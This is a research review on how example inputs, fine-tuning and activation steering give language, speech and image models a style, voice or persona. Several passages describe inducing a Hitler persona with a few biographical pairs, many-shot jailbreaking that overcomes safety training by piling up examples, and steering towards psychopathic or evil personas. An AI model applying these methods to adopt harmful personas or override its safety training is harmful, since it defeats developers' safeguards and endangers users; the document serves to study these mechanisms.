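# How examples in the input give generative models a lasting style, voice or persona

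## What an exemplar is and where a model can hold what it shows

Generative models are computer programs trained on large collections of human work to produce text, speech or pictures. Many can adopt a writing style, a character, a speaker's voice or a drawing style when their input includes an example of it. Such an example, called an exemplar, is material that a user supplies for the model to imitate, rather than a description of the wanted result. Researchers use the term in-context learning when the input alone changes a model's behaviour. Lee, Sabran and Saxe contrast it with fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, the numbers that store the results of its training.

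A few lines of dialogue can be enough to give a model a persona. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, placed question-and-answer pairs before a conversation with Llama 3.3 70B, a chat model from Meta. Each pair stated a harmless biographical fact about Adolf Hitler in the first person, such as a birthplace in Austria near the German border, without naming him. After about six pairs, the model answered as Hitler half the time when asked about its name, parents and birth. Other characters take more pairs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, repeated the procedure with 15 historical figures and period types, from Charles Darwin to an unnamed Athenian chronicler, and needed 32 pairs to reach an average of about 50%.

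In speech, the exemplar is a recording. VALL-E, a text-to-speech system from Microsoft, takes a text and about three seconds of someone's speech, and reads the text aloud in that person's voice. King (2025), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, notes that the output also picks up the emotion in the recording and the sound of the room, and that the user cannot control what carries over.

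A user can give an image model a painting as the exemplar, ask for a new scene, and get that scene in the painting's style. Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, studied this behaviour in Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, using drawings of people and animals. Their instructions never named the style, so any cartoon look in the new picture had to come from the reference drawing.

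Exemplars are useful because the rest of the input leaves so much open. King gives the example of "I like apples", which a speaker can stress on any one of its three words. Averaging the possibilities would produce a reading that no person would give, so a generative model draws one plausible version at random. The exemplar changes which versions are plausible, and may do little more than that. King points out that VALL-E's demonstration samples fail to reproduce Scottish accents, and suspects that the system can only draw on the range of its training data. King bases this on listening to samples, not on a controlled test, but de Wynter's *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (2025) makes a related argument that language models rely on both prior knowledge and the exemplars in the prompt.

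### How the models work, in outline

A model processes its input as a sequence of tokens, small units such as pieces of words, slices of sound or patches of a picture. Speech systems get their tokens from an audio codec, a program that compresses sound into codes. By King's figures, five seconds of speech is 250 to 400 time steps, so a three-second exemplar is roughly 150 to 240. At each position in the sequence, the model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers revise in turn.

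Attention lets each position take in information from other positions. The model computes a query, a key and a value for every position, each a list of numbers. It compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the matches into shares that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. Position *i* receives Σ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ, where *v*ⱼ is the value at position *j* and the share *a*ᵢⱼ grows with the match between query *i* and key *j*. Language models usually compute the keys and values of earlier tokens once and store them, so those of an exemplar at the top of a long conversation remain available and can still affect the latest word.

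Language models are autoregressive, meaning they produce one token at a time and add each new token to the input for the next. Many speech systems work the same way with audio tokens. Diffusion models, which are more common for pictures, start from random noise and refine the whole picture step by step. In FLUX.2, the text instruction, reference picture and noisy new picture form one long sequence, and attention can connect any two parts of it. Some speech systems combine the two methods, using an autoregressive model for the overall sequence and a diffusion component for the fine detail of the sound.

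### Three places to hold a trait

The simplest arrangement leaves the exemplar in the input, where every new token can attend to it. The Hitler persona and VALL-E both work this way. *Alania-2* (2026), a paper on a Turkish speech system, describes this kind of voice cloning as the continuation of a short audio prompt. If the user removes the exemplar and starts again, the trait disappears. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the model never adopted the character's identity when the prompt contained no biographical pairs.

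Removing an exemplar partway through can leave some of its influence behind. Replies the model has already given in a borrowed character stay in the conversation and can themselves serve as examples. Something similar happens within a single pass through FLUX.2. Ge and colleagues cut the reference picture off from the rest of the computation at different depths. In the examples they show, an early cut removed the cartoon style, but a cut after the eighth block of layers left it intact, even though they had also blocked the direct route from the reference to the new picture. By that depth, the text instruction's positions had already picked up the style, and they passed it on to the new picture.

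A speech system can instead reduce the recording to a speaker embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that summarises the voice, and supply it at every step. The operator can then delete the recording and keep the voice for as long as the vector is kept. *21Codec* (Lindevelt, Verberne and Broekens, 2026) uses a speaker embedding in its decoder, the component that turns audio tokens back into sound. In live use, a decoder receives its tokens in short chunks. Without a speaker vector, it has to infer the voice afresh from each chunk, and the output can drift between speakers within one utterance. 21Codec conditions every frame on the same embedding, and the voice stayed steady across chunks. Swapping the embedding put the same words into another voice. When both recordings were in the same language, listeners rated the output's likeness to the new speaker at 3.58 on a five-point scale, compared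 with 3.89 for two genuine recordings of one person. However, the speech was less clear, with a speech recogniser getting 9.5% of the words wrong, against 4.7% for a version of the codec without the speaker vector.

A system that relies on a speaker vector can lose the voice altogether without it. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) disabled the speaker vector in the speech model dots.tts, and similarity to the original speaker fell from 0.849 to 0.006, where 1 is a perfect match (*Decodability Is Not Controllability*). A vector also holds only what its encoder keeps. According to King, the networks that produce speaker vectors learn to distinguish people using short clips, so they capture the physical sound of the vocal tract and mostly miss accent and personal habits of rhythm and intonation. That is enough to guide a capable model towards a similar-sounding voice, but not to reconstruct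 how someone speaks.

Fine-tuning puts the trait into the weights. The best-known example for images is DreamBooth, which researchers at Google introduced in 2022. It trains an image model further on a handful of photographs of one subject, such as a particular dog, and ties that subject to a rare word. Users can then put that word in their prompts instead of the photographs. Fine-tuning can also put a persona into the weights. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 of the Hitler facts. With no examples in the prompt, the model identified as Hitler in 71% of answers after two passes through the data and in 99% after five.

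Deleting the training examples at that point changes nothing, and countering them in the prompt becomes less effective the more the model has been trained. The same researchers added contrary examples to the prompt, in which the assistant described itself as an AI, and scored how acceptable the model's answers to unrelated questions were. The contrary examples restored 68% of the lost score in the model trained for two passes, but only 14% in the model trained for five. But changing the weights does not guarantee a constant trait. King reports that Parler, a speech model that takes written descriptions of a voice, still varied the speaker's identity after fine-tuning on one person's recordings.

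Many systems use more than one of these arrangements. Alania-2 offers both instant cloning and fine-tuned cloning, and dots.tts combines its speaker vector with activations computed from the reference recording. Sturgeon and colleagues also combined arrangements when they tested their fine-tuned characters with a description of the character still in the prompt, so their results cannot separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt.

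### Persistence, separation and override

The same three questions apply to a persona, a voice and a drawing style: whether the trait persists as the output gets longer, whether it can be separated from everything else in the exemplar, and whether something else can override it. The answers to these questions may differ.

Here, a "persistent" trait is one that lasts within a context but not beyond it. A context is everything the model has to work with in a given run: the instructions, the exemplar and its own output so far. The next conversation starts with the default persona, the helpful assistant that developers train chat models to play, unless a memory feature copies the old text, including the exemplar, into the new input. Within a context, a trait can drift, meaning that it moves away from its starting point or from the reference. These are different measures, since a synthetic voice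 that stays steady for an hour may have been a poor likeness of the reference from the start.

Separation is difficult because an exemplar contains several traits at once. Three seconds of speech contain a voice, a mood, an accent, room acoustics and some words. A painting has subjects and a layout as well as a style, and researchers call it content leakage when these appear unintentionally in the new picture. Personas also include values. The Hitler facts concerned matters such as favourite music and daily habits, yet they also changed the model's answers to unrelated questions.

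A researcher can test for override by putting the exemplar in conflict with something else, such as an explicit instruction or a set of contrary examples, and counting how often the output follows each. How easily a trait can be overridden depends largely on where the model holds it. The operator of a system like 21Codec can override a voice by supplying a different vector, even mid-stream, whereas a trait in the weights may need more training to undo.

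### Tools for tracing a trait

From outputs alone, researchers can tell that a model's voice drifted or that it stopped keeping to a persona, but they can learn little about how an exemplar affects the output. To learn that, they have to examine the model's activations or alter them.

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a property can be read from a model's activations. Sturgeon and colleagues trained probes on activations for 800 true and 800 false statements, then applied them to new statements while the model was playing a character. They warn that such a probe may detect how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model represents it as true.

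A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express activations as the sum of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, like a particular sound or laughter. They don't have to choose the properties in advance, as they would for a probe, but they do have to work out afterwards what each feature means.

Steering changes the activations directly, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is a direction the researcher picks and α sets the strength and sign of the push. The direction may come from a sparse autoencoder, or it may be a persona vector, the difference between the average activations with and without a trait. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes one feature that controls the speed of speech. Pushing it one way stretched the voiced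 part of the output from about 4 seconds to 10.6, and pushing it the other way cut it to 2.75, with the same words. Another feature changed whether the speaker sounded male or female.

Researchers can also copy activations from one run of a model into another. Ge and colleagues ran FLUX.2 twice with the same instruction but different reference pictures, and copied the activations at the text positions from the first run into the second. The second picture usually took on the style of the first run's reference, but not the face of the person in it. Researchers can also block one group of tokens from attending to another and see what is missing from the output. When the text positions could not attend to a clip-art elephant, the new picture showed a realistic elephant.

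Reading a property from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it, because a probe can find information that no later step draws on. Zheng and colleagues identified speakers with 97% accuracy at a layer of one speech model where none of their edits produced the intended voice. 21Codec is a milder example. A probe on its tokens picked the right speaker out of 41,481 in about 5% of attempts, thousands of times better than chance, but listeners mainly heard the voice in the embedding.

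For this reason, evidence from steering, copying and blocking carries more weight than evidence from probes, but it can also mislead. A strong push can ruin the output without producing the intended trait, so careful experiments compare it with an equally large push in a random direction. Blocking can hide a path's real effect, because the trait may still reach the output by another path. Ge and colleagues' interventions on colour and style sometimes failed, and they suspect that FLUX.2 has backup paths they did not map.

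## How examples in a prompt become an internal representation of style and persona

Some of the first general-purpose AI assistants took their manner from examples. Their developers started with a base model, a language model that has learned only to continue text. Such a model may answer a question, but it may also repeat it or add more questions. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic put 14 fictional conversations with a helpful assistant, about 4,600 words in all, before the user's message. The model then continued the text as the assistant. Two members of the team had written the conversations without trying to optimise them. None showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. The examples had produced a persona whose behaviour went beyond what they showed, perhaps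 because, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) suggests, base models already contain helpful human characters on which the default persona draws.

The prompt improved the models' scores for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and larger models gained more. It made small models worse at other tasks, but left large ones about as capable as before. The team also kept the effect after removing the examples, by fine-tuning a copy of the model to produce the same next-token probabilities without them as the original did with them. This worked better than fine-tuning on the conversations themselves. Askell and colleagues expected prompting to have limits, since the output of a model that imitates a helpful assistant may also imply that it can do things it can't, such as book a flight.

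*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a method that places three fixed question-and-answer pairs and a set of general instructions before every query. Each example answer follows the style of a commercial chatbot, with a friendly opening, a detailed list and a closing summary. On 1,000 test instructions, base models with this prompt matched or beat some fine-tuned versions of the same models, including Llama-2-70b-chat.

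The researchers took answers from a chat model and checked how its base model ranked each token given the same preceding text. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved stylistic words such as "However" and "Thank", and they became rarer as the answer went on. By the middle of an answer, the base model had several sentences in the assistant's voice to use as an example.

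### What a handful of examples can transmit

URIAL's success did not carry over well to other models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to a question and a follow-up on a ten-point scale. Llama-3-70B scored 6.40 with URIAL, against 8.74 for the fine-tuned version. URIAL matched fine-tuning on the first question for only two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested. Follow-ups were harder, and the base version of GPT-4 fell from 7.96 on the first question to 5.04 on the follow-up, while the fine-tuned GPT-4 scored about 9 on both.

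The three URIAL examples each contain only one exchange, which may explain the drop. Extending the examples to two exchanges raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on follow-ups from 5.31 to 6.44 but hardly changed Mistral-7B's. Adding more high-quality examples also helped, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30. Some of the original effect had little to do with examples. When set to always pick the most likely token, Mistral-7B scored 6.61 with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

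Zhao and colleagues then took the examples apart to see which pieces the models used. These are the scores on the first question with URIAL's three examples:

| Contents of the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers to others of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
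| Questions with answers to a different kind of question | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers alone did nearly as well as complete pairs, which is consistent with the models mainly picking up a style of answering. The researchers also attribute the very low scores in the fifth row to answers in the wrong style, but this is less certain because an answer to a different kind of question also has the wrong content. Content mattered more with six examples, three of them chosen by search. In that setting, Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.81 with correct pairs and 6.98 with answers alone.

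The idea behind these experiments is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly everything in its original training and that later training mostly selects a format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this measurable in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when the program can use the model's weights. A prompt or a small set of training examples counts as part of such a program, so one can compare the two in bits. Programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong results on some tasks. Getting the best results from a base model typically took megabytes or gigabytes, but after further training, far shorter programs reached the same level. This fits URIAL's record well, since a short prompt can draw a good deal out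 of a base model, but not everything that fine-tuning can.

These experiments show that a few examples can transmit a register and a layout, but they do not establish how well examples transmit an ordinary person's writing style. An answer can score well on MT-Bench by being helpful and well organised, without resembling anyone's prose. To test imitation, researchers would have to hold back some of a writer's texts, generate new ones from the rest, and see whether readers or an authorship classifier could tell them apart. Neither Lin and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues ran such a test, since their target was a generic assistant.

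### From repeated patterns to a portable task

Each layer of a language model runs many attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Every head has its own queries, keys and values, and researchers can switch heads off one at a time to see what the model loses. The best-known kind, the induction head, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat", for example, a second "The cat" makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying, in both large and small models.

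The evidence is strong for literal patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with artificial token sequences. When the induction heads were switched off, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters performed at chance, and a model with 3 billion did somewhat better. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

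Copying can't explain how a model learns from a few word pairs to translate into French or give opposites, because the right answer may appear nowhere in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a few heads carry a compact summary of the task. To find them, the researchers recorded each head's average output at the last token of prompts that demonstrated a task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and put the recorded averages back one head at a time. The heads that did most to restore the correct answer, ten of them in the model GPT-J, supply the function vector:

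*v*ₜ = Σ *ā*ⱼₜ

Here *ā*ⱼₜ is the average output of head *j* on task *t*, and the sum runs over the selected heads.

The researchers tested this vector by adding it to the activations for a prompt with no examples. Across six simple tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The researchers counted only questions the models had answered correctly with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the demonstrated ability the vector restored. The vector worked best when added to the early and middle layers and lost most of its effect in the late ones, which suggests that it triggers a computation that later layers carry out.

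Other researchers independently reached a similar idea, called task vectors. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) describes these as compact representations of the task that abstract away from the particular examples. Task vectors and function vectors seem to hold similar information, according to *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), although its attempts to use function vectors on prompts without examples failed in Google's Gemma 3 models.

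*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models of up to 7 billion parameters. Few heads score near the top as both types, but the two scores are correlated, so removing induction heads can also remove function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt avoided that overlap, removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy badly, but removing induction heads from models of more than a billion parameters hurt it no more than removing random heads. Many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and change later in training.

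Induction heads still mattered on another measure, which compares how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. In all but the smallest models, removing them generally hurt performance on this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads could copy a writer's catchphrases and punctuation, which recur in the text, while a dry tone would need something more abstract. This is a guess by analogy, because Yin and Steinhardt didn't test either kind of feature.

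### How several examples combine

In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how a model turns several examples into one function vector. They extracted a vector *v*ᵢ for each example by blocking attention so that the last position could attend only to that example and the query. A weighted sum of these vectors, Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ, came close to the vector for the whole prompt, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, where 1 means the same direction. Adding the sum to prompts without examples also recovered most of the full vector's effect.

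Models tend to give more attention to later examples and to those that leave less doubt about the task. An example that fits two rules gets less attention than one that fits only one, and the difference grows when the model can compare the examples with one another. Wang and colleagues studied only tasks with short answers, such as naming a country's capital, but if personas work the same way, a biographical fact that fits one person should influence the model more than a fact that fits thousands. A Bayesian account, which treats examples as evidence, implies the same.

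The most detailed map of the process covers an even narrower task. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters up to a dozen sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. The model then had to label a new sentence. In Qwen3-4B, the researchers traced the answer through four steps:

1. About twenty heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, pleasant or unpleasant, into the position of the label that follows it. Each label position now holds both a class and a label.
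2. At the end of the prompt, about ninety heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the stored classes, and copy the labels that match.
3. A signal computed in earlier layers opens this lookup if some label has appeared more than once. Otherwise the heads attend mostly to the start of the prompt and favour no label.
4. About two dozen heads push against the most recent label. Without them, the model leans towards whichever label it saw last.

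The researchers checked these steps by moving activations between prompts that differed in only one place. Swapping the labels acted through the attention values at the label positions, while changing a sentence's class acted mainly through the keys. The heads that do the matching carried only about 60% of the effect of changing the class, so the account is incomplete even here. Gao and Gao explicitly leave out long-form tasks, where a style or persona would show.

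When an output is longer than one word, the trait has to reach every new token. When Todd and colleagues used a function vector in running text, they added it again at each token. An exemplar that stays in the input can also influence every later token, because each one can attend to it. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the prediction made at the 101st token in Llama 3 70B can draw on the previous 100 positions through 64,000 separate channels, each carrying 128 numbers. A single vector may capture the gist of an exemplar, but the model has access to much more information than that.

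### Persona vectors

Research on personas also looks for directions that can be moved from one input to another, but it usually gets them from instructions. In the standard method, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, researchers write five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and the other tells it not to. The model answers the same 20 questions under each prompt, giving 200 answers in all. The persona vector at a given layer is then

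*v* = (1/|*T*|) Σ *h*(*x*) − (1/|*N*|) Σ *h*(*x*)

where the first sum covers the set *T* of answers with the trait, the second covers the set *N* of answers without it, and *h*(*x*) is the model's activation averaged over all the tokens of answer *x*.

The layer matters, and researchers choose it by experiment. *Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) follows Chen and colleagues in using layer 20 of 28 for most traits in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B. Averaging activations over whole answers suits a trait that runs through everything a model writes, but the activations partly reflect the words in those answers, such as the sycophantic words in a sycophantic answer. Researchers therefore still have to steer with the vector to confirm that it affects the trait.

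Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, used one vector both to measure and to change altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. They measured it by projecting the activations for an answer onto the vector (*s* = *h* · *v*). Instructions to be generous raised both this score and the ratings of a second model acting as judge. But instructions to be selfish gave much the same scores as no instructions, so the vector may track how generous an answer is but not how selfish.

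The researchers changed the trait by steering the model with the vector at layer 20. In a game where the model received $100 and decided how much to give another player, it gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the vector added at three times its normal strength. Steering in the opposite direction had weaker and less consistent effects, and strong negative steering made the model more generous again in two games.

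The model's choices did not always match its words. With a vector for forgiveness, the judge rated the model's answers as more forgiving, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In one game, it spoke of rebuilding confidence but then cautiously sent the other player only about $30. Anyone checking for a persona by the wording of the answers would have missed this. However, Sun and Zhang tested only one model and used the same judge to rate the answers and extract the choices.

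All these vectors come from instructions, whereas the Hitler persona described earlier came from example dialogues. For simple tasks, instructions and examples produce overlapping but different representations. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) reports that function vectors made from instructions raised accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. On prompts with shuffled examples, they did less well than vectors made from demonstrations, and combining the two kinds helped. We can therefore only infer that a persona learned from examples uses the same direction as one requested in a system prompt. A direct test would be to extract a vector for the same character from each kind of prompt and try it on the other.

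### Style modulation heads

Adding a persona vector at high strength tends to make the text incoherent, and Izawa and colleagues found that ordinary benchmarks can miss this. In both of their main models, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most half a percentage point for five of the six personas, even at strengths that made the text incoherent. They suspected that the problem comes from adding the vector to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results. Researchers usually add it there, but doing so may amplify unrelated information along with the persona.

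They therefore looked for where the persona first enters the stream. They extracted persona vectors from the inputs and outputs of each layer and compared their directions. The direction shifted abruptly after one attention layer (layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B) and then stayed stable. They scored each head in that layer by how far its output pointed along the layer's overall persona vector. The same three heads scored highest for all six personas, which ranged from evil to humorous. The researchers named these heads style modulation heads.

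Steering only these heads gave a better trade-off between trait strength and coherence in most conditions. For the humorous persona in Qwen2.5-7B, it reached an average trait score of up to 60.7 while keeping coherence above 80 out of 100. Adding the vector to the residual stream reached 17.8 or 29.6, depending on the position. Across six personas, each strengthened in one test and suppressed in another, steering the heads worked best in 11 of 12 cases for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama.

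The researchers also switched heads off while a system prompt asked for a persona. The trait faded quickly, but knowledge and coherence held up, and switching off random heads had no such effect. This is good evidence that the heads help produce the persona rather than merely correlate with it. However, the experiment removed the leading heads from three layers of Qwen in turn, so it is stronger evidence for a small group of heads than for exactly three. Two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, had such heads in several layers.

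The name "style modulation" may also imply too sharp a split between style and substance, since the heads affected sycophancy and the invention of facts as well as humour. When Izawa and colleagues strengthened harmful personas, steering these heads sometimes damaged knowledge and instruction following more than steering elsewhere in the model did. They conclude that harmful responses involve more than style. Every persona in the study came from a system prompt, so it is also unclear whether these heads respond to personas conveyed by exemplars as they do to those given in instructions.

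### The geometry of personas

Adding and averaging persona vectors assumes that the space between personas is flat, so that the midpoint between two characters is a sensible blend of both. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) tested this assumption in *PersonaManifold* with about 2,000 personas, 500 of them literary characters and the rest everyday types such as a conflict-averse paediatrician. They described each persona in a system prompt, asked the model 40 questions, subtracted the activations for a neutral prompt from those at the end of its answers, and averaged the differences. In three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the resulting points varied along roughly 15 to 23 independent dimensions. That is far fewer than the thousands of numbers in an activation, but many more than the five traits in psychology's standard personality model.

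The points also seemed to lie on a curved surface, so a straight line between two personas could pass through activations that correspond to no persona, just as a straight line between two cities on a globe runs underground. The researchers instead linked each persona to its near neighbours and measured distance along the shortest chain of links. They counted a link as longer if it ran in a direction in which personas rarely differ.

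The researchers tested which distance better reflects behaviour on sets of three personas, two that answered situational questions alike and one that answered very differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similar pair was closest 62.1% of the time by straight-line distance and 68.2% by distance along the surface, where guessing would give 50%. The improvement held in all three models, but curvature explains only part of it, because weighting the directions unequally in a flat space already gave 2 to 2.5 percentage points. A 68% success rate is also modest given that the researchers had chosen sets with large differences in behaviour. An average activation from one layer misses much of what distinguishes one persona's behaviour from another's.

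Curved paths were most useful for blending personas. For the pairs of personas whose straight and curved paths differed most, taking the curved path raised the consistency of the blended persona's replies in Llama from 0.58 to 0.72, where 1 means all replies are alike. Where the paths nearly coincided, the two methods performed about equally well. Human raters also found dialogues from curved paths somewhat more natural, scoring them 3.82 out of 5, against 3.41 for straight paths. However, Xu and colleagues represent each persona by a single average, so their map can't show how a persona varies between conversations.

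## How many examples it takes to change a language model's persona

A chat model often still answers as the default assistant after two or three examples of a persona in its prompt, but it may answer almost entirely in character after a dozen. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equation that predicts how many examples this change takes. The equation treats the model as if it were choosing between two explanations of the text so far, that the persona is speaking or that it isn't. Each example counts as evidence for the persona, while activation steering counts as a change in the odds before any examples. The researchers call the resulting probability the model's "belief" in the persona, but the mathematics doesn't depend on whether a model can believe things.

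### Examples as evidence

Call the persona *c*, everything else *c′*, and the examples *x*. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the odds of the persona:

*p*(*c*|*x*) / *p*(*c′*|*x*) = [*p*(*c*) / *p*(*c′*)] × [*p*(*x*|*c*) / *p*(*x*|*c′*)]

The first bracket holds the prior odds, meaning the odds before any examples. The second compares how well the two explanations predict the examples. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so evidence builds up as a running total, the log odds. A sigmoid function turns that total back into a probability:

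*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Log odds of −4, −2, 0, +2 and +4 correspond to probabilities of 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The curve of probability against log odds is therefore steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

Bigelow and colleagues assume that an explanation loses a fixed amount of log probability each time an example contradicts it. If every example fits the persona, only the alternative explanation loses log probability, so the evidence for the persona grows in proportion to *N*, the number of examples. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) reports this kind of linear growth in a controlled test where small models had to infer a hidden task from noisy demonstrations. The amount of evidence depended on how well the demonstrations identified the task, and adding demonstrations that carried no information about it produced no evidence.

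Large language models usually learn more slowly than this. Earlier work had found that a model's error on the next example keeps falling as the prompt gets longer, but by less and less, following a power law. One such study, by Anil and colleagues in 2024, concerned many-shot jailbreaking, in which a user fills a long prompt with examples of behaviour that the developer tried to train out. Bigelow and colleagues build this slowdown into their equation by letting the *n*th example add only about *A*/*n*^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the first *N* examples gives approximately

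Σ *A*/*n*^α ≈ [*A*/(1 − α)] × *N*^(1−α) = γ*N*^(1−α)

where the constant γ sets how strongly the examples count. If α is 0.5, the evidence grows with the square root of *N*, and doubling it takes four times as many examples. Bayes' rule does not predict this discount. The researchers added it because models behave that way, so the equation is partly a theory and partly a summary of earlier measurements.

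Steering enters through a second assumption, that a persona corresponds to a direction *d* in the activations and that its log odds rise in a straight line as the activations *h* move along *d*. Adding *d* at strength *m* then changes the log odds from *d*·*h* + constant to

*d*·(*h* + *md*) + constant = (*d*·*h* + constant) + *m*‖*d*‖²

The extra term is the same whatever the prompt contains, which is why Bigelow and colleagues treat steering as a shift in the prior and not as more evidence. Writing *a* for the effect of one unit of steering gives the full equation:

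log odds = *a*·*m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

Here *b* is the log odds with no examples and no steering. It is negative for any persona the model would not normally adopt.

### The crossover point

The persona becomes more likely than not when the log odds pass zero. Setting the equation to zero and solving for the number of examples gives the crossover point:

*N*\* = [−(*a*·*m* + *b*) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

The formula applies only when *a*·*m* + *b* is negative. Otherwise the persona already has a probability of at least 50% before the first example.

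As an illustration, with values chosen for easy arithmetic and not measured in any model, take *a* = 1, *b* = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The log odds are then *m* − 4 + √*N*. Without steering, the crossover comes at 16 examples. Steering of +1 towards the persona lowers it to 9, and steering of −1 raises it to 25. The equation gives these probabilities of an answer in character:

| Examples | Steering −1 | No steering | Steering +1 |
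|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 1.8% | 4.7% |
| 4 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 26.9% |
| 9 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50% |
| 16 | 26.9% | 50% | 73.1% |
| 25 | 50% | 73.1% | 88.1% |

The effect of steering depends on how many examples the model has already seen. With no examples, steering of +1 raises the probability by about 3 percentage points, which a tester could easily miss. With 16 examples, it raises it by 23. A change that looks harmless in a short test could therefore push the model into the persona in a longer conversation. The table also shows that a user needs nine more examples to offset one unit of steering against the persona, and would need another eleven to offset the next.

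The prior matters in the same way. If *b* were −8 instead of −4, the crossover would move from 16 examples to 64, but it would still exist. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) used a related equation to study safety training. They compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the version that Meta had trained further as a chat model. The further training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but examples taught the behaviour just as readily as before. Training had lowered *b* and left γ unchanged, so a user with enough room in the prompt could overcome the lower prior by adding more examples.

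### How well the equation predicts real models

Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on five sets of 1,000 yes/no questions, each built around one persona. Three personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic, one rejected morality, and one believed that life has no meaning. Each question presented a statement and asked whether the model would say it. The persona's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, so a model couldn't match the persona just by agreeing with everything. The researchers put up to 128 questions with the persona's answers in the prompt, then measured the probability the model gave to the persona's answer to a new question. For each number of examples, they averaged the results over 100 random selections.

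They also steered the model at 29 strengths, using the difference between its activations for contrasting answers. With more examples, the probability of the persona's answer in Llama-3.1-8B rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as the equation predicts. Steering towards the persona moved the whole curve left, so fewer examples were needed, and steering away moved it right.

For each model and persona, the researchers repeatedly fitted the four constants *a*, *b*, γ and α, each time leaving out a few neighbouring steering strengths and then predicting the results at those strengths. The average correlation between predictions and measurements was 0.98 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. For the crossover point, the correlation was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen.

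The equation also worked for Llama-3.1-70B, which needed only a few examples to match a persona (correlation 0.98). It worked somewhat less well for traits that models already tend to express, such as an interest in science (0.87). The correlation was 0.96 for a task with no persona, in which the examples swapped the usual labels for good and bad financial news. The model needed far more examples for this task than for a persona.

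These correlations are impressive for an equation with four constants, but the test was fairly easy. Most of the held-out steering strengths lay between strengths used for fitting, and the fitting data covered every prompt length. The results are therefore little evidence of how well the equation would predict a persona nobody had measured. Finding the crossover point for a new persona would still require running the model on some examples.

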